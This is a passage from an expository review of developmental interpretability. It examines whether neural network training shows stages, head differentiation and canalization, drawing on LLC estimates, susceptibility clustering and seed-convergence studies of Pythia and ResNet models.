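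The shrinking normalization weights may explain why the LLC falls in the regression model. When one of these weights reaches zero, parameters that act only through it no longer affect the output. Each parameter that stops having any effect lowers the LLC by 1/2, so the total fall of 56.4 is equivalent to losing about 113 of the model's 52,000 parameters. The weights collapsed even though training included no added penalty for large weights.

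The learning rate schedule may also explain part of the fall in the LLC. The learning rate rose steadily until step 250,000 and then decreased, while the LLC fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Lau and colleagues had found that higher learning rates lower the LLC of an image classifier. The schedule cannot explain LM3, because the language model's learning rate was constant.

Hoogland and colleagues leave the question of cause open, partly because their argument about collapsed weights requires the weights to reach exactly zero, but many only become small. They also don't know whether the collapse explains the whole fall in the LLC. An experiment could address part of the question by preventing the normalization weights from shrinking and checking whether the LLC still falls and the model still becomes fragile.

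### Stages or S-shaped curves?

As with the toy model, the plateaus might simply come from the transformer learning large patterns before small ones. In deep linear networks, researchers can calculate this behaviour exactly under suitable starting conditions, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* describes.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the correct multiplier is s. If u and v start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps makes their product a = uv grow according to

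da/dt = 2a(s − a)

This produces an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because a is small, and at the end because little error remains. Suppose the network learns two such patterns separately, with s = 3 and s = 1, and both products start at 0.001. The larger pattern goes from 10 to 90 per cent of its final value between times 0.97 and 1.70, and the smaller one between 2.35 and 4.55. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, it falls from 5 to about 0.5, levels off, and then falls to zero.

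The pauses happen near saddles, so researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning. No valley appears or vanishes. Starting both products at 0.00001 lengthens the gap between the two rapid periods from about 0.65 to 2.2, but each rapid period takes as long as before. An experimenter can therefore make the steps in the loss curve look more or less distinct by changing the size of the starting weights.

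This account explains why a language model might learn frequent bigrams before rarer patterns. But it is incomplete for these transformers, because the language model never paused at a saddle in the strict sense. Saddle-to-saddle learning in linear networks also produces steadily more complex solutions, so the stages where the LLC falls are a problem for this theory too.

Developmental psychologists had faced the same question. Jean Piaget held that children's thinking develops in stages, and critics asked how anyone could tell a stage from gradual improvement. *Stagewise Cognitive Development* (van der Maas and Molenaar, 1992) took its criteria for a stage from catastrophe theory. Its model uses the same potential as the earlier example of a splitting and vanishing valley, and two smoothly varying conditions control the behaviour.

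Piaget's stages are relatively stable ways of thinking, separated by periods of reorganization. Hoogland and colleagues instead use "stage" for a period of change between plateaus, which is closer to what a psychologist would call a transition. Psychologists' tests therefore apply to what happens within LR2 or LM4, and neither stage passes them just by having a plateau at either end.

The potential implies several observable signs of a genuine transition. Behaviour should jump while the conditions change smoothly. A jump caused by an equally abrupt change in conditions, such as a child starting at a new school, doesn't count. If many individuals are near the transition, their scores should form two peaks with few scores in between, because the intermediate state is unstable. The transition should also show hysteresis, meaning that the jump back happens at a different point from the jump forwards,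 and divergence, meaning that a tiny initial difference leads two individuals to very different outcomes.

Van der Maas and Molenaar argue that one sign may not be enough. For instance, ordinary S-shaped curves can produce two peaks. If each learner improves rapidly for one week, and the learners start at random times over ten weeks, only about a tenth of them will be partway through at a typical moment, and the rest will cluster near the bottom and the top.

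Hysteresis is a more discriminating test, but it needs a condition that the experimenter can move in both directions. In this theory, neither time nor the number of training steps is such a condition. For a transformer, one candidate is the share of training text that contains repeated sequences, which an induction circuit helps to predict. An experimenter could raise that share until the circuit forms, then lower it. If the circuit survived well below the share at which it formed, that would be evidence of hysteresis. The network would need time to settle after each change, because a network that is merely slow to unlearn would produce the same delay.

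Hoogland and colleagues did not design their experiments for these tests. They did not change their data sources during training, and five seeds are too few to reveal a two-peaked distribution. The seeds also followed much the same sequence, with no sign of divergence.

### The negative result of 1996

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar had already applied catastrophe theory to neural networks in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks* (1996). PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, an approach to neural networks that was popular in psychology at the time. The researchers repeated earlier simulations in which a network learned balance-scale problems. In these problems, a child or a network predicts which side of a beam will go down, given weights at various distances from its centre.

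They found no evidence of stage transitions in the network's performance. Similar analyses of children's development had found such evidence, so they concluded that PDP networks could not reproduce this feature of the children's data. According to an honours thesis by Schapiro, Jansen and van der Maas later examined children's balance-scale performance for two peaks, an inaccessible middle, hysteresis, sudden jumps and divergence.

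Raijmakers and colleagues ran a second simulation, using a discrimination-shift task, to find out what kind of learning the network was doing. In this task, a learner first finds out which of several objects to choose and then has to adapt when the correct choices change. The network behaved as if it had learned links between particular objects and responses, without the intermediate rules that Piaget's followers attribute to older children.

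Hoogland and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that the idea of stages in neural networks is decades old, although its result was negative. The result shows that researchers can apply these criteria to a network and that a network can fail them. An LLC boundary is an easier test to pass, because any curve that flattens enough will have one. The negative result does not settle the question for transformers, which have a very different design, and Raijmakers and colleagues speculated that other architectures might develop in stages.

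### Transitions in larger models

A change can look sudden in one measurement and gradual in another. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, studied transformers, mostly shallow ones, on algorithmic tasks, where performance often stays flat for a long time and then improves sharply. During the plateau, the networks often learned an interpretable part of the solution. Their output also tended to be repetitive, and their internal representations of different tokens became almost parallel.

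The networks' attention patterns improved slowly throughout the plateau, before the loss dropped. When Gopalani and Hu intervened on attention, the length of the plateau changed significantly. This result identifies attention as a bottleneck, and it is better evidence of causation than two curves changing together. Gopalani and Hu also found the repetition and the nearly parallel representations early in the training of Pythia and OLMo, two families of large language models, so these effects occur outside artificial tasks.

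Measurements that reveal this kind of hidden progress are called progress measures. Researchers often design them around a mechanism they already understand. The LLC's main practical advantage is that it requires no such knowledge, so it could in principle reveal a change that nobody had thought to look for, although researchers would still have to work out what had changed.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements to follow a document's representation from layer to layer. The first measures how distinct the document's tokens are from those of other documents, compared with the variation within the document. The second estimates how many directions that variation occupies. Together they place the document at a point on a plane, and the point moves as the document passes through the network.

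Song and colleagues compared eight trained models from five families with 156 networks whose internal parameters they had replaced with random numbers. Documents in all the trained models entered a small central region and stayed there, while those in most of the random networks drifted away towards its edges. To describe the motion, they fitted the equation

vₜ₊₁ = αvₜ + F(xₜ) + ηₜ

where vₜ is the latest movement on the plane, xₜ is the current position, t counts layers and ηₜ is noise. The force F near the centre was a saddle in the random networks, pulling documents in along one direction and pushing them away along another. In the trained models it pulled them in from every direction.

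A change from saddle to attractor during training would resemble a biologist's bifurcation more closely than an LLC boundary does. The moving point also represents the network's activations, which match a cell's state better than the network's parameters do. Song and colleagues followed this change through the training of one model, Pythia-1.4B. Motion near the centre went from spreading out to contracting, and they interpret training as a phase transition.

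The change of sign alone doesn't show that the transition was abrupt. A quantity that starts on one side of zero and ends on the other must cross zero somewhere, even if it changes smoothly. Song and colleagues also use the training step as their controlling quantity, so they can't use it to test for hysteresis because it only increases.

The founders of developmental interpretability have lowered their expectations since 2023. Hoogland and colleagues now expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to affect the LLC of a whole network enough to appear between plateaus. To find smaller changes, researchers have begun measuring the LLC of individual parts of a network on different kinds of data.

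## Do the parts of a network differentiate like cells?

Hoogland's claim that training takes a network from a "pluripotent" state to a "differentiated" one is easiest to test on attention heads. To differentiate as cells do, heads would have to start interchangeable and settle into a few types that recur across training runs. They would also have to lose potency, meaning a head with one role would become less able to take on another.

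Heads in the same layer meet the first condition by construction. A transformer layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so swapping all the weights of two heads leaves the network's output unchanged. Heads in different layers are not interchangeable, as the induction circuit shows.

### The learning coefficient of a single head

The ordinary LLC measures how the volume of low-loss settings shrinks when every parameter can move. Wang and colleagues introduced a refined LLC, which holds everything outside one part of the network at its trained values and measures the volume for that part alone. The researcher can also compute the loss on a different kind of data, such as computer code. For a part V and data q′, the definition is

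λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂ [vol(t/2) / vol(t)] as t → 0

where vol(t) is the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within t of its trained value. The result is again a number of bits.

The refined LLCs of a network's parts need not add up to the LLC of the whole network. Suppose a network multiplies its input by x and then by y, and the correct multiplier is 1, so that the loss is proportional to (xy − 1)². At x = y = 1, changing either weight alone raises the loss quadratically, so each has a refined LLC of 1/2. The whole network also has an LLC of only 1/2, because a decrease in y can cancel an increase in x. A head's refined LLC therefore describes how freely its weights can vary while the rest of the network is held fixed.

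Wang and colleagues make the estimates with the noisy sampler described earlier, but vary only the chosen head's weights. The method has the same weaknesses, so they do not guarantee the values, but they are more confident in how the estimates rank the heads.

### How the heads separated

Wang and colleagues studied the two-layer language model whose stages Hoogland and colleagues had mapped. They first worked out what each of its 16 heads did by the end of training. For each head, they replaced the output with its average over the data (mean ablation), found the 1,000 tokens whose predictions worsened most, and checked which kinds of pattern those tokens belonged to.

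Five heads had specific jobs. Two attended to the previous token, one attended to the current token, and two were induction heads. The other 11 were grouped broadly as "multigram" heads, which help predict common short sequences such as "years ago" or the bracket that closes an earlier one. This group is partly a catch-all, since it includes every head that did not fit elsewhere.

The refined LLC curves of the heads were similar early in training and then diverged. Clustering programs given only these curves, with no information about the heads' functions, produced groups that largely matched the head types. In the second layer, the first division separated the two induction heads from the six multigram heads. There are 28 ways to choose two heads out of eight, so this is unlikely to be luck. The match was weaker in the first layer, where the coarsest setting grouped one multigram head with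 the previous-token and current-token heads. The researchers also chose the number of clusters by eye, because the standard scores did not work well with only eight curves per layer.

Simpler measurements did not separate the second-layer heads as well. Based on a measure of total curvature, one of the induction heads could plausibly have been grouped with the multigram heads, and the same head was hard to pick out from the effect of ablating it. Second-layer heads that had memorised more sequences had higher final LLCs, and those that followed a simple rule, such as induction or bracket matching, had lower ones.

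Wang and colleagues ran a sharper test by changing the data. Code repeats variable names and syntax, so they expected induction heads to have a higher coefficient on code than on ordinary text. They expected the opposite for heads specialised in phrases that are rare in code. Both predictions held. The two induction heads also had different coefficients on code, although their coefficients on ordinary text were almost identical by the end of training. This suggested that the head with the higher coefficient had specialised in code-like patterns, and ablating it did mostly harm the model's predictions on repeated sequences with punctuation and special characters. These predictions follow from what the refined LLC measures, not from embryology.

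The researchers then trained three more networks. The table uses their labels, in which the first digit is the layer (0 or 1) and the second is the head (0 to 7).

| Run | Previous-token heads | Current-token head | Induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 0:1, 0:4 | 0:5 | 1:6, 1:7 |
| Seed 2 | 0:1 | 0:6 | 1:0 |
| Seed 3 | 0:4 | 0:2 | 1:6 |
| Seed 4 | 0:0, 0:3 | 0:6 | 1:1, 1:3 |

The same types of head appeared in every run, though in different places and sometimes in different numbers. This is good evidence for the second condition, at least in this design. Clusters fitted to the first run mostly classified the heads in the other runs correctly, but they misclassified a previous-token head as a current-token head in seed 2 and failed to separate the current-token head in seed 3. The timing varied more than the types did. In some of the runs, the LLC of the whole network never showed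 the fall that defines stage LM3, although Hoogland and colleagues had found this fall in all five of their runs.

Attention heads can separate without any special mechanism. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), a theoretical study, follows a few heads in a simplified model with one signal of constant direction and others whose sign flips. Two heads stayed more alike when the constant signal was strong and less alike when a flipping signal was strong. With more heads, some moved further from the common direction. The word "differentiation" has also been used outside embryology. Wang and colleagues cite the psychologists Timothy Rogers and James McClelland, who in 2004 described "waves of differentiation" in networks that learned concepts, and attributed the timing of these waves to which properties occur together in the data.

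### Can a mature head still change its role?

Wang and colleagues found several heads that changed roles during training. The two previous-token heads of the first run began as multigram heads. At step 8,500, head 0:7 helped complete words such as "Fitzgerald" and "transactions", but by the end of training it handled brackets instead. Head 0:0 first attended to spaces and later became a multigram head. At step 8,500 it also predicted "ago" in phrases like "one year ago". Later, head 1:0 predicted "ago" in those phrases, and 0:0 predicted it only at the end of words like "Santiago".

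A cell also passes through temporary states before it matures, so early changes like these are compatible with the analogy. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes something closer to a cell lineage. It compares induction heads with "function vector" heads, which carry a compact representation of the task illustrated by a prompt's examples. The paper reports that many function vector heads start as induction heads and change gradually, and that no head in the models studied made the opposite change.

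Changes late in training fit the analogy less well. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces the heads that Pythia models use to make verbs agree with their subjects. In the model with a billion parameters, two heads in one layer handled almost all of the agreement early on. By step 18,000 a head in another layer had become the most important, and it remained so until training ended at step 143,000. No model examined had the same three leading heads at step 2,000 and at the end of training, and the leading heads often changed after the behaviour had stabilised.

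*Time Course MechInterp* (2025) reports that heads in a large language model begin with general roles and specialise later, which is the order an embryologist would expect. But the most specialised heads, those tied to particular answers, were the least stable group. The overlap between the group's members at the second-last checkpoint and in the final model was only 0.2, the same as for two sets of six heads with two in common. Some of this turnover may come from heads close to the cut-off for membership, which a slight change can move in or out of the group.

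None of these studies tested whether parts of a network lose potency, the range of things they could become under other conditions. Embryologists test for this loss by transplanting tissue to a different place in an embryo. The tissue was already committed if it develops as it would have in its original place rather than like its new neighbours. Swapping two heads in the same layer would not test this, because the swap does not change what the layer computes. Observing an undisturbed training run is not enough either. A head may keep its role for 100,000 steps only because the role lowers the loss, so gradient descent never pushes it towards another.

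An experimenter could test whether heads lose potency during training by changing the training data. They would take checkpoints from several points in training, remove from the data the patterns that a given head predicts, and add a new pattern that a head in that layer could learn. The control would be a copy of each checkpoint with that head's weights reset to random values. If heads from later checkpoints learned the new role more slowly than heads from earlier ones, and more slowly than the reset heads, they would have lost potency. The learning rate would have to be the same for every checkpoint, since lowering it would make any head look committed.

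### Measuring a response without retraining

The refined LLC gives one number for a head and a dataset, while a newer measure, the susceptibility, gives one for a head and a single token in its context. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) took the idea from physics, where magnetic susceptibility describes how strongly a material responds to a weak magnetic field. In a network, a small change in the training data takes the place of the magnetic field.

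Their calculation starts from a quantity φ, the rise in the average loss L when one head's weights move away from their trained values and all the others stay fixed. Next, they imagine replacing a small share h of the data with data of another kind. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average value of φ would change as h rises from zero, divided by the sampler's constant nβ. Measuring this directly would require a new round of sampling for each kind of data. A short calculation shows that it is unnecessary, because for a token y in a context x,

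χ = −Cov[φ, ℓ − L]

where ℓ is the loss on that token. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The researchers can therefore disturb a head once, many times over, and record how the loss on every token moves along with the average.

Suppose a head has a single weight w, the average loss is w², and the loss on one token is kw² plus a constant. With nβ = 30 and no pull towards the checkpoint, the susceptibility is −(k − 1)/1,800. A token with k = 3, whose loss rises more than average when the head is disturbed, gets about −0.0011. A token with k = −1, whose loss falls, gets about +0.0011. Baker and colleagues call a negative value "expression", because the head seems to help predict the token, and a positive value "suppression". These names can mislead, because a token with k = 1/2 also gets a positive value even though the head helps predict it, just less than it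 helps predict the average token.

The researchers then build a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, and use principal component analysis to find which heads vary together, a method they call structural inference. In each layer of the two-layer language model, the first component was nearly the same for all heads. The second gave the heads of the induction circuit, including the current-token head, the opposite sign to the rest. The split appeared in all four seeds they examined, although the method had no information about which heads belonged to the circuit. This is strong evidence that the method can find a known structure, although that structure accounted for only 1.83 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 0.39 per cent in the second.

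A head's susceptibilities correlated very little with the damage done by ablating it. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that susceptibilities add new information. The weak correlation also means that ablation, the most familiar test of what a head does, cannot confirm the reading of individual values as expression or suppression. Baker and colleagues name sampling quality as the method's main limitation, because successive samples are correlated and the effect of the sampling settings is poorly understood.

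### Token sequences as cells

Biologists who study embryos often measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell and plot the cells so that those with similar profiles lie close together. *Embryology of a Language Model* applies this procedure to the two-layer model. Each token in its context stands for a cell, and its susceptibilities for the 16 heads stand for the cell's gene expression profile. The researchers plotted 260,000 tokens at steps 900, 9,000, 17,500 and 49,900, the approximate ends of four of the stages. They coloured the tokens by eight simple patterns, such as the start of a word, a number or a repeated sequence.

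The work on refined LLCs treats heads as the cells that differentiate, whereas the embryology study treats heads as genes and pieces of text as cells. The text is not part of the network, and it does not divide or have descendants. It is also the same at every checkpoint, while the network's response to it changes. Researchers can therefore measure the same "cell" at every age, which is rarely possible in biology because measuring a cell's genes usually destroys it.

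The plot of the finished network is a long, thin shape with coloured stripes, which the researchers call the "rainbow serpent". They describe its layout as a body plan. Tokens that the heads broadly suppress lie at the front, and those they express lie at the rear. A second axis runs from a "belly" of repeated sequences to a "back" of word endings.

The first axis accounted for 98.81 per cent of the variance at step 900 and 95.19 per cent at the end, so the heads had separated very little by this measure. If every pair of heads were equally correlated, these figures would imply correlations of about 0.99 and 0.95. A token's average response across all 16 heads therefore describes almost all of its profile. Evidence of differentiation has to come from the remaining variance, which grew fourfold, from 1.19 to 4.81 per cent. Sampling noise could explain part of that growth, but probably not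 all of it, because the second axis is related to the induction circuit. Among repeated sequences, the share of variance along this axis rose from 2.3 to 6.4 per cent between steps 9,000 and 17,500, as the circuit formed and the serpent in the plot thickened.

The study's main discovery was the "spacing fin", a group of space characters that sticks out from the body. Most of them follow other spaces, and the number of preceding spaces increases towards the fin's edge, where some tokens have hundreds before them. The researchers infer that the network has developed a way to count spaces, perhaps using many heads, but they have not worked out how. It may also depend on their tokenizer, which often gives each space its own token. Wang and Murfet later stunted the fin by changing the training data, and produced a similar one for brackets.

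The four seeds produced similar plots. The same kinds of token lay in the same regions, the stripes ran the same way, and each plot had a spacing fin, even though different heads were responsible in each network. In seeds 1 and 2, but not in seeds 3 and 4, a group of space tokens first broke away from the body. The researchers did not examine the later seeds closely enough to explain this difference. They attribute the common layout to the networks' shared design and data, which is a simpler explanation than a developmental programme, and the plots give no evidence against it.

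### What the plotting method can distort

The plots come from a program called UMAP, which links each point to its nearest neighbours and then looks for a two- or three-dimensional arrangement that keeps neighbours together. Distances between far-apart groups in the plot mean little. UMAP also tends to draw dense and sparse regions as equally dense, and when it uses too few neighbours it can show clusters that do not exist.

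The researchers varied UMAP's number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and dismissed anything that did not appear throughout that range. They also changed how closely UMAP could pack points, which made little difference. They supported the main claims with measurements that did not depend on UMAP. The two axes come from principal component analysis, and the average susceptibilities of space tokens change with the number of spaces before them.

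These checks support the axes and the sensitivity to runs of spaces. The fin's shape has less support because it disappears in a plot of the first three principal components, where the same tokens form a dense cluster inside the head. The information that sets the fin apart must lie in the remaining components, which together hold only 1.61 per cent of the variance. UMAP is useful because it can reveal such a small effect, but the fin's size in the UMAP plot doesn't measure its importance to the network. The researchers also advise caution about the serpent's geometry.

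The labels "anterior" and "posterior" add no information to the measurement, because any cloud of points has a direction of greatest variance and the labels could have been swapped. In an embryo, the front-to-back axis is a direction in physical space, and signals along it help determine what cells become. The network's axis summarizes responses, and the study did not show that a token's position on it influences what happens to that token later in training.

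### From embryology to spectroscopy

A follow-up by Gordon, Baker and colleagues, *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026), still measures susceptibilities but replaces the embryo analogy with one from chemistry. It likens them to the frequencies of light that a substance absorbs, which chemists use to infer its structure. The researchers studied Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, using 780,000 tokens in context and 32 components of the network. They used UMAP only for illustration.

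To find groups, the researchers linked each token to its 45 nearest neighbours in the full 32-dimensional space and searched for sets with low conductance. Conductance is roughly the share of a set's links that lead outside it, so a random set scores close to 1 and an isolated group close to 0. The search returned 510 clusters. A language model labelled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90 per cent of their members.

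The clusters reflect function as well as spelling. An asterisk used for multiplication falls in a different cluster from one that marks italics, while "will", "must", "should" and "would" share a cluster when they follow a subject. Gordon and colleagues also compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, few of which are active at once. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, because none were available for the smaller one, so the mismatches are hard to interpret.

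To test whether the results depended on the shape of the loss landscape, a control replaced the usual sampling with random noise that ignored the loss. The noise produced 288 clusters instead of 510 and no longer separated opening from closing quotation marks. The landscape therefore contributes something, though much of the structure appears without it. The first component accounted for 71 per cent of the variance with the usual sampling and 87 per cent with noise, so a dominant axis, like the one that runs the length of the serpent, can evidently arise without the landscape.

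Gordon and colleagues also explain why clusters should form. They break the statistics of text into "modes", patterns that link certain contexts to certain continuations. Suppose one kind of full stop always precedes a capital letter, another always precedes a new line, and a third precedes either. There are two modes, one for the typical mixture of continuations and one for the contrast between them, and the ambiguous full stop has no weight on the second. A token's susceptibility is the sum of the network's responses to each mode, weighted by how well that mode explains the token. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar profiles. The theory, which uses the mathematics of small responses, also predicts that during development the response to a mode is close to zero until the network has learned that mode.

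The clusters found in Pythia-14M remained coherent when the researchers measured them in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. But clustering the larger models from scratch gave only 241 to 358 clusters, although more finely specialised networks might be expected to give more. The researchers suspect this is because their sampling and distance measurements become less reliable as models grow.

Embryology suggested a practical method to the researchers, which was to plot response profiles at successive points in training and investigate any large change of shape. They found the spacing fin this way. Grouping heads that respond together resembles how biologists group genes, but Baker and colleagues had already derived it from physics. Waddington's picture would add the prediction that fine groups form by splitting from coarser ones, as cell types do. Gordon and colleagues examined only finished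 models, so their results don't show how the 510 clusters formed. Running the same search on a series of Pythia checkpoints would show whether the clusters branch or appear one by one.

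## Is neural network training canalized?

The main papers in developmental interpretability discuss universality rather than canalization, and their evidence is mostly that separate training runs have similar results. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the field as the study of developmental stages, phase transitions and symmetry breaking. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that attention heads specialise in predictable ways across seeds and architectures. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* comes closer to canalization by suggesting that researchers borrow the idea of robustness from systems biology.

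The generalized Hopfield network that learned handwritten digits is an exception. *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks* calls its learning canalized in Waddington's sense, because memories that end as the same digit follow nearly the same route and separate only late in training. When the researchers trained the network on only 1s, 4s and 7s, the memories stayed close to a single plane between the first split and the second. This fits Rand and colleagues' geometric definition of canalization in cells, in which paths from different starting points converge. It is weaker evidence about whether learning recovers from a disturbance partway through training, and the final proportions of memories representing each digit often depended on where the memories started.

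Canalization has other meanings elsewhere. *Continual Developmental Neurosimulation Using Embodied Computational Agents* (2021) proposes a "canalization function" for simulated agents, a switch that moves development onto a new trajectory, which is more like a fork in Waddington's landscape than the walls of a valley. In models that treat each gene as on or off, a rule is "canalizing" if one input can determine the output regardless of the others. For example, if a gene is on whenever A is on, or whenever B and C are both on, then A is a canalizing input. Kadelka (2025), in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks*, points out that such definitions describe single rules, whereas Waddington meant the ability of a whole developing system to stay on its normal course.

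### Four measurements

Runs can be similar without being canalized. Ten runs with the same design, data source and learning rate schedule may turn out alike because little disturbed them. Runs that start close together can also stay close without anything drawing them together. A different seed is a disturbance, since it replaces every random starting parameter, but it comes only before training begins, so it cannot test for homeorhesis, the return to a developmental path after being pushed off it.

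*Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles* (2026) counts a disturbed run as stable if its performance returns to the earlier level within a limited time. In Waddington's terms, this is homeostasis. A test for canalization should instead check whether a network that was improving when it was disturbed catches up with an undisturbed copy, which has kept improving.

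Canalization then makes four claims that researchers can measure.

| Claim | Experiment | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs shrinks | Train with many seeds and compare the runs at each checkpoint | The runs stay as far apart as before, or move further apart |
| A disturbed run rejoins its path | Push one of two identical runs, then train both on the same batches | The gap between the runs persists or grows |
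| Recovery works up to some limit | Repeat with larger and larger pushes | Even the smallest push has a lasting effect |
| Similar runs hide differences that stress reveals | Test similar runs under increasingly unusual conditions | The runs remain as similar as before |

Models of on-off genes suggest a way to score the second claim. Researchers change one gene and count how many genes differ a step later, as Kadelka describes. An average below 1 means that disturbances die out, and an average above 1 means that they grow. For a pair of training runs, the equivalent is

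R = (distance between the runs at the end) / (distance just after the push)

If R is well below 1, the disturbed run is rejoining its path. If R is 1, it is travelling alongside.

The distance can be measured in behaviour, internal structure or parameters, and the answer may depend on the choice. Reordering the neurons in a layer, for instance, moves the parameters a long way without changing any output. *Canalization and control in automata networks* (2013) draws a similar distinction in biology between the stability of biochemical interactions and the stability of the organism's traits. Networks that behave the same can also have developed differently. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) points out that a final checkpoint does not show whether a network improved steadily or in a short burst.

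### Do runs with different seeds converge?

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, followed Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with five seeds for each size. At every checkpoint they compared pairs of models' next-token probabilities at 4,662 places in a text, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

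The models converged, diverged, and then converged again. Until about step 16 the gap between them hardly changed, and every model gave all tokens nearly equal probability. Between steps 16 and 256 the models became much more alike as they learned how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000 they diverged sharply as they started to use context. They then slowly converged again, starting around the time induction heads formed. Larger models converged faster in this last phase, while the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

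The models' loss fell throughout, but two models' predictions can both become more accurate while growing further apart. Suppose the correct probability for a token is 0.4 and both models start at 0.01. If one rises to 0.3 and the other to 0.5, both have improved, but their predictions now differ by 0.2.

The convergence before step 256 is the best candidate for a chreod in these results, because networks with unrelated starting parameters arrive at nearly the same predictions. It also has an ordinary explanation, which is that token frequencies are the best prediction a model can make without context, so any model that learns to predict without context will end up predicting them. The later divergence is evidence against the first claim, at least for behaviour as a whole. The models finished close together for frequent tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of", but for rare tokens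 they finished further apart than they had been before training.

The models come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a collection built to study such differences. It contains ten seeds at each of the five sizes, each trained for 143,000 steps. For a given size, accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, but the individual answers were not. Agreement between seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. If a question has four equally popular answers, a score of 0.5 means that two models choose the same one 62.5 per cent of the time. The early peak may be less impressive than it looks, since van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the models were at first choosing the same wrong answers.

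The internal measurements were more regular. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical and other information from the models' internal representations. The amount of information the probes could read followed similar curves for every seed, as did the speed at which the representations changed. The models evidently acquire the same kinds of information at about the same time, but these results do not show that they store it in the same way or use the same circuits.

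For the parameters, van der Wal and colleagues calculated summary statistics, such as the overall size of the weights, and used them to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. In 48 of the 50 runs, the network passed through the states in order without going back. At 160 million parameters, for example, the last change of state came at about step 100,000 and typically varied by only 1,600 steps between seeds. But every run had the same learning rate schedule, which acts as a shared clock, and the researchers note that the speed of change in the representations roughly followed it.

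The two exceptions were seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters. In both runs, the loss spiked, accuracy fell suddenly, and the finished model did worse than the others. Their parameter statistics had departed from the usual sequence long before their accuracy fell. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that the final predictions of these two models were much further from those of the other seeds. The two runs are a natural experiment in homeorhesis, and neither had returned to the usual path by the end of training. The cause of the disturbance is unclear, so they cannot show how large a disturbance a run can recover from. Seed 3 was one of the five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues used, so four of the ten possible pairs at that size include an abnormal run. Their results probably understate how much normal models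 of that size converge.

### What happens when researchers split a run in two?

In 2019 Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues developed a method that comes closer to testing for homeorhesis. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, they trained an image classifier for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training the copies on different random batches. They then blended the two finished networks by averaging their parameters in varying proportions. If W₁ and W₂ are the finished networks and E is the error rate, the barrier between them is

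barrier = max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. A high barrier means that the copies have settled in separate low-loss regions, with worse networks on the straight line between them. Frankle and colleagues ignored barriers below 2 percentage points.

When split at the very start, all but the smallest networks developed barriers so high that some of the blends did no better than guessing. Copies of ResNet-20, a network for classifying small photographs, had no barrier if the split came after 2,000 of the 63,000 training steps, or 3 per cent of the way through. ResNet-50, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, had to be 20 per cent of the way through. The barriers were the same when some of the networks got a full-length run after the split, with the learning rate schedule restarted. This suggests that the result isn't explained by copies that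 separate later having less time to drift apart.

Different batches push the copies apart at every step, so this method cannot measure the effect of one disturbance. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) gave both copies identical batches and disturbed the weights of one copy once. At the start of training, changing a single weight of ResNet-20 produced a high barrier at the end. The network became much less sensitive within the first 0.5 per cent of training. Halfway through, a disturbance had to be about a tenth as large as the network's starting weights to leave a barrier.

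The two copies reached similar accuracy, but their internal representations diverged, so test scores alone would not have revealed the effect of the early disturbances. The barriers remained even after the researchers reordered one copy's neurons to match the other's as closely as possible. Better matching methods might still lower the barriers, though Kwok and colleagues consider this unlikely.

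Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, found the same pattern with a single push of size 10⁻⁷. When they applied it early, the copies ended with a barrier between them and gave different answers on many test images. For the classifier VGG-16, this sensitivity ended at about step 2,500, when the path of training also changed direction.

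Early training is therefore the opposite of canalized in its parameters and internal structure. In the fly embryo, early differences in protein levels shrank, whereas here a negligible difference grows until it separates the finished networks. Later training looks more like Waddington's valley, since small pushes no longer send a network into a different region. But although no barrier separates a disturbed network from its copy, it doesn't rejoin the copy's path. Kwok and colleagues found that the distance between the copies' parameters grew as training continued, so R was above 1. Even copies with no barrier between them had somewhat different internal representations.

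Zhou and colleagues also examined how a training step on one image changes the network's output on others. After the sensitive period, this pattern of influence kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions, which they call a cone. The cone resembles a valley in Waddington's landscape, but they measured it in undisturbed runs. We cannot tell from these runs whether training is canalized, because a network that had simply begun to change more slowly would also stay near its earlier course.

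Sensitivity also does not always decrease with more training. Kwok and colleagues took BERT language models from three points in their original training and fine-tuned them on five new tasks. On two of the tasks, pushes produced the highest barriers in the models that had trained longest. If training carried networks down an ever deeper valley, those models should have been the hardest to divert.

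### Lasting damage from early data

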